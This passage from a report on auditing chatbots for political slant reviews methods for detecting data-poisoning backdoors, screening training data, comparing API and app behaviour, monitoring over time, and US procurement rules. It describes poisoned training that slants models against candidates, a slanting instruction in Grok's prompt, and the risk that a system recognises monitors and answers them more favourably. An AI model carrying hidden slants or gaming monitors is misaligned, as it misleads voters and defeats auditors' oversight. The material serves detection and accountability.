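Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a more encouraging result for backdoors that someone installs through the labels on training examples. Such training works only if the model can learn from the examples which inputs should set off the backdoor. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same training and end up with a model that recognises the trigger. If the original model misses a share ε₁ of the inputs that should trigger it and misfires on a share ε₀ of the others, then

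error rate of the defender's copy ≤ the larger of ε₀ and ε₁

A trigger too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was designed to be unlearnable.

However, the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. For shading, that means questions already known to get slanted answers. Kaneko's result would help an auditor who has found a slant against Dorsey work out whether it extends to his allies or his party, but it would not help an auditor who is unaware of any slant.

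### What inside access adds

An auditor with access to the training data can search it for slanted examples. Lamerton and Roger had a second AI model rate random samples of 100 training conversations for how concerning they were. The model picked out planted examples even when they were a small share of the data, though less precisely as the share fell.

Samples of 100 would often be too small. In the 2023 experiment that slanted a model against Joe Biden, 52 of 52,000 examples were enough, and a random sample of 100 would have had only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Screening all 52,000 would be feasible, but the text used in a model's first round of training is much larger. The planted examples in Lamerton and Roger's study were also far more alarming than a slightly unfair paragraph about housing permits. None of the filters that Draganov and colleagues tried was reliable.

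An auditor who has the weights but not the data can look for traces of the training. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a suspect model with the original model from which someone fine-tuned it. For each token in the vocabulary, the method calculates how strongly the fine-tuning changed the model's response to that token, written σ. All fine-tuning of the same model tends to change the same tokens most, so Khilar also measures several harmless fine-tuned versions and calculates

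z = (σ − average σ in the harmless versions) / standard deviation of σ in the harmless versions

The token with the highest z is the method's candidate for part of the trigger. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top candidate out of roughly 50,000 tokens was part of the real trigger phrase. The method never runs the suspect model, so the auditor doesn't have to guess which input will make the model misbehave.

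Khilar tested the method only on fixed trigger phrases and on models with no more than half a billion weights. An attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The method may also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that scored a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion, when guessing would score 0.5. The method works least well on common words. It could return a politician's surname, but harmless fine-tuning on recent news would also change a model's response to that name.

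Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained backdoored models to name their own triggers. A backdoored model normally can't do this, because it has learned what to do when the trigger appears and not what the trigger is. The researchers first trained each model on its own training examples in reverse, so that it had to produce the request from the answer. Then they repeatedly asked it to propose a trigger, attached the proposal to ten requests, and checked how often the model misbehaved. The reward was

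reward = (success rate + success rate × score for shortness) / 2

so a short proposal earned nothing extra unless it worked. On a scale from 0 (no overlap with the real trigger) to 1 (an exact match), the models scored at most 0.008 before this second stage and between 0.54 and 1.00 after it.

All five backdoors in the study had fixed strings as triggers, and the method would need changes to find a trigger that is a subject. The researchers could attach a string to any request without changing the rest of it, but adding Dorsey's name to a question about Lindqvist changes what the question asks. The developer also has to know what misbehaviour to look for. The backdoors Shen and colleagues used made models produce gibberish or comply with harmful requests, which a judge can recognise from one answer, while recognising shading usually requires comparing answers.

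Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. Lamerton and Roger describe a blind auditing exercise by Marks and colleagues, in which one group trained a model with a hidden objective and other groups, with different levels of access, tried to discover it. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into separate features that people can label, could recover the objective. Asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. However, Khilar cites an attempt to find semantic triggers with sparse autoencoders that succeeded on toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones.

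| Method | What the auditor needs | Tested on semantic triggers? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening training data (Lamerton and Roger) | The training examples | Yes, and it found most planted examples less precisely as they became rarer |
| Relearning the trigger (Kaneko) | The weights and labelled examples | No, only on patterns of grammar, style and word choice |
| Reading the weights (Khilar) | The weights, the original model and several harmless versions | No, only on fixed phrases |
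| Training the model to name its trigger (Shen and colleagues) | The weights, the training examples and a test for misbehaviour | No, only on fixed strings |
| Sparse autoencoders | The weights and a running copy | Yes, with success only on toy backdoors |

The training data is currently a better place than the weights to look for political shading. An inspector who finds 50 disapproving answers about one candidate in a fine-tuning set can read them and ask who put them there.

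### Whether the tested system is the one people use

Most audits use an API because it is cheap and easy to automate. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured how much using the API instead of the ChatGPT website can affect the results. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half through the API and half through the website. An AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and research assistants graded the replies. OpenAI offers the two API versions specifically so that people can evaluate how the models behave in ChatGPT.

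In one study, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouraging delusions, through the API as on the website. It referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the website did worse, so an auditor can't correct for the gap by assuming that the API always exaggerates a problem. The study had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and access route, and none were about elections, so it shows that large gaps are possible but not how large they are for political slant.

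*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, a bigger comparison, found smaller gaps. It covers seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine tests, including tests of social bias and sycophancy. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and answers were slightly more consistent. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) reports that other studies found ChatGPT's website and API select different sources. This difference matters more for questions about candidates.

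Testing the app directly avoids the problem but is slow. The nine-test comparison used no more than 150 questions every three hours to stay within the companies' limits. At that pace, the 11,850 pairs needed to find a moderate slant on any of 150 topics would take almost 20 days of continuous questioning, and the chatbot might change during that time.

If a company publishes its system prompt, an auditor can add it to API requests to get answers closer to the app's. The nine-test comparison included this method, using system prompts that were circulating publicly. The prompts changed some results but did not reliably eliminate the difference between API and app answers. They may have been incomplete or out of date, or other parts of the system, such as filters, may have caused the difference.

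A published prompt can give much stronger evidence of shading than of neutrality. The line about Musk and Trump in Grok's prompt was proof of shading once users found it. A prompt with no such line proves little, because the company may have left out some of the instructions or may be running a different text, or the slant may be in the model's weights. Outsiders can partly check a published prompt by counting tokens. Convovo's requests to Grok contained about 1,240 tokens that the team had not written. If xAI published a text and said it was the whole addition, researchers could at least check whether its length matched.

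Companies generally don't reveal which exact version of a model produced an answer in their apps. They could identify it with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. An auditor would record the hashes of the weights and instructions they examined. Each answer in the app would then carry a signed record of the hashes in use, and anyone could check whether they matched the auditor's.

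The signature on each record would have to come from someone other than the company, or from hardware the company can't secretly reprogram, because a dishonest company could otherwise sign a false record. The records would also have to cover the filters and any stored information about the user. Retrieved pages differ from one question to the next, so the system would have to log them separately. Even a perfect record would prove only that the voter got the audited system, so its value depends on how good the audit was.

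Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having a developer prove mathematically that it carried out the training as agreed. This would take considerably more computing than the training itself, and the proof would have to cover the starting random numbers, because the backdoors the researchers designed are hidden there. It also works only if the customer can specify the correct training procedure in advance, which someone who buys a chatbot because the developer knows how to train one can't do.

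**Access for auditors.** Companies could more simply let independent auditors query the complete system, including its instructions and filters, through an API. Kirgis and colleagues ask companies to provide API versions that match the app as closely as possible. Auditors could check more if they also had the history of changes to the system prompt, the fine-tuning data and the weights, under a confidentiality agreement. The public would then have to trust the auditors, which is a reason to have several of them and to let the companies' critics choose some.

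### Whether the system stays the same

An audit's results can go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API tests from October 2025 with another researcher's tests of the same API versions that August. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed, though the model's name was the same. ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times, so differences in testing method probably don't explain the reversal.

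Continuous monitoring is meant to catch such changes. Voting Monitor, the tracker with 274,931 answers, asks ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the same questions every day. In a typical question, an undecided voter names an issue and a priority, such as limiting oil drilling in Alaska, and asks which candidate fits it best. In the 30 days before November 1, 2026, at least one of the four chatbots named a different candidate from the others 42% of the time.

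Voting Monitor also compares the chatbots' choices with polls. In the Ohio Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown led by 4.6 points in the polls and by 23 points among the chatbots' answers. In Maine, the Democrat led by 0.7 points in the polls, but the chatbots favoured the Republican Susan Collins by 12. These gaps are poor evidence of slant, because a candidate's popularity doesn't determine how well their positions fit a voter's priorities. The data are more useful for comparing each chatbot's answers with its own earlier ones. If Collins's lead among the answers jumped from 12 points to 30 overnight, with no news about either candidate, there would be good reason to ask the companies what they had changed.

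Metaxa and Engler want permanent monitoring of this kind, covering far more than elections. Their project, AI Watchman, queries models about hundreds of social and political topics every week. In August 2025, it detected what may have been a substantial increase in GPT-4.1's refusals on content related to Israel. A month later, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more requests about abortion, then returned to its usual rate within a week. Metaxa and Engler stress that the timing can't prove that OpenAI made a policy decision, but a one-off audit would probably have missed the change.

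Weekly testing would still give only one or two readings of a slant that lasted the ten days before an election. More frequent testing costs more, and Metaxa and Engler estimate that each question needs 15 to 25 repeats for a reliable result. Asking four chatbots ten questions about each of 1,000 local races, with 20 repeats, would produce 800,000 answers in a single round, almost three times as many as Voting Monitor had collected in total. Metaxa and Engler propose that universities and foundations share the infrastructure and that companies give researchers cheaper access. They also want legislators to protect researchers from lawsuits, because some social media companies have taken legal action to discourage similar work.

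A company could also learn to recognise a monitor that asks the same published questions every day and give it better answers than voters get. Monitors can guard against this by keeping some questions secret and by collecting answers through volunteers' own accounts, as the Princeton team did.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the most direct rules apply to language models that the federal government buys. President Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires these models to meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", they must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas".

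The neutrality principle has two large gaps as a rule against shading. It forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements, so a slant that comes from one-sided press coverage may not violate that part. It also allows such judgements if the user asks for them or can readily see them, so a company could arguably comply by publishing a slanted instruction.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) contains the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB's) instructions to agencies for carrying out the order. Since December 11, 2025, every new federal contract for a language model has had to include the two principles, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures. Sellers must provide basic documents about the model and a way for users to report violations. Agencies can also ask for system prompts,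 details of filters, and the results of bias tests, such as tests that use paired prompts on political topics. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding the weights where practicable. Without the weights, agencies can't use most methods of inspecting a model's internals. The instructions expire after two years unless OMB extends them.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a contract clause under which a model must not consistently help or hurt any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user asks for a particular perspective. If a supplier breaks the clause and doesn't fix the problem, the department can withhold payment or stop using the system. The table compares the clause's requirements with the three doubts about an audit.

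| Doubt | What the supplier must do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden exception | Run bias tests, including prompt pairs where feasible, on sets of questions the government approves | The tests can miss any topic that isn't in the approved sets |
| Different system | Describe the system prompts on request, and any changes made to another company's model | Nothing proves that the description matches the running system |
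| Later changes | Give advance notice of major changes and check compliance again every year | The list of changes that need notice doesn't mention system prompts, and a yearly check would miss a short-lived slant |

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, took longer to settle its wording. It published a draft in March 2026 and a revised version in the summer. The revision required suppliers to ensure that a model is "developed and monitored" according to the principles (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still objected to parts of it, including the neutrality principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued the clause around the start of October, ahead of formal rulemaking. It took effect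 on October 19 with some of the changes industry had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon issued guidance for its own buyers that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

None of this directly governs the chatbot a voter uses at home. A company may sell the government a version with different instructions, and the test results go to the agency rather than the public. Metaxa and Engler cite a review of state laws on AI and elections, which found that no proposal to address election misinformation from chatbots had passed.

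The European Union's rules reach further because they don't depend on a government purchase. Metaxa and Engler write that the code of practice accompanying the EU's AI Act requires developers of large language models to reduce the potential for harmful manipulation, which they think could include manipulating a model's political answers. A deliberate campaign against a candidate might well qualify, but this duty doesn't require developers to treat every pair of candidates alike, and an accidental slant would be harder to fit under it.

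### Who decides what counts as neutral

The best argument for the American rules is that a large customer can get information that outside researchers can't. A company that ignores a university's request for its system prompt has to take the same request seriously when a federal contract depends on it. An expert quoted in Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) called the instructions "refreshing" and argued that enforceable rules reward companies that already build their systems carefully. Another good argument is that a government serving people of every party shouldn't run a chatbot that favours one party.

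The main worry is that the officials who judge neutrality belong to one of the sides. The executive order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes as a threat to reliable AI, according to Roytburg's *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* (2025). GSA's March draft also named DEI as an "ideological dogma" that models may not favour. The draft let the government assess a system itself and suspend it until officials were satisfied, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Americans disagree about DEI along party lines, so a rule that names it and no comparable idea on the right fails the test that a paired-query audit applies to chatbots. A later administration could use the same powers against other ideas.

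Metaxa and Engler call the order "misguided and harmful" and expect legislators to make more attempts, some sensible and some badly designed, to control what models say. They mention a prediction that some laws will stop chatbots from giving information about reproductive health care. It would be hard to prove that the order had led a company to adjust its consumer chatbot too. Roytburg describes strong political pressure on Anthropic when it published its even-handedness test in November 2025, but the company had been training Claude for even-handedness since early 2024, before the order existed.

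Record-keeping requirements don't have to come with the power to define neutrality. The Energy Department's general ban on favouring any party or viewpoint would work without a list of forbidden ideas, and so would its rules on bias tests and notice of changes. If agencies published the test questions and results, people who distrust the administration could check whether officials were applying the same standard to both sides. Voters would also see some of the evidence that the contracts now reserve for the buyer.
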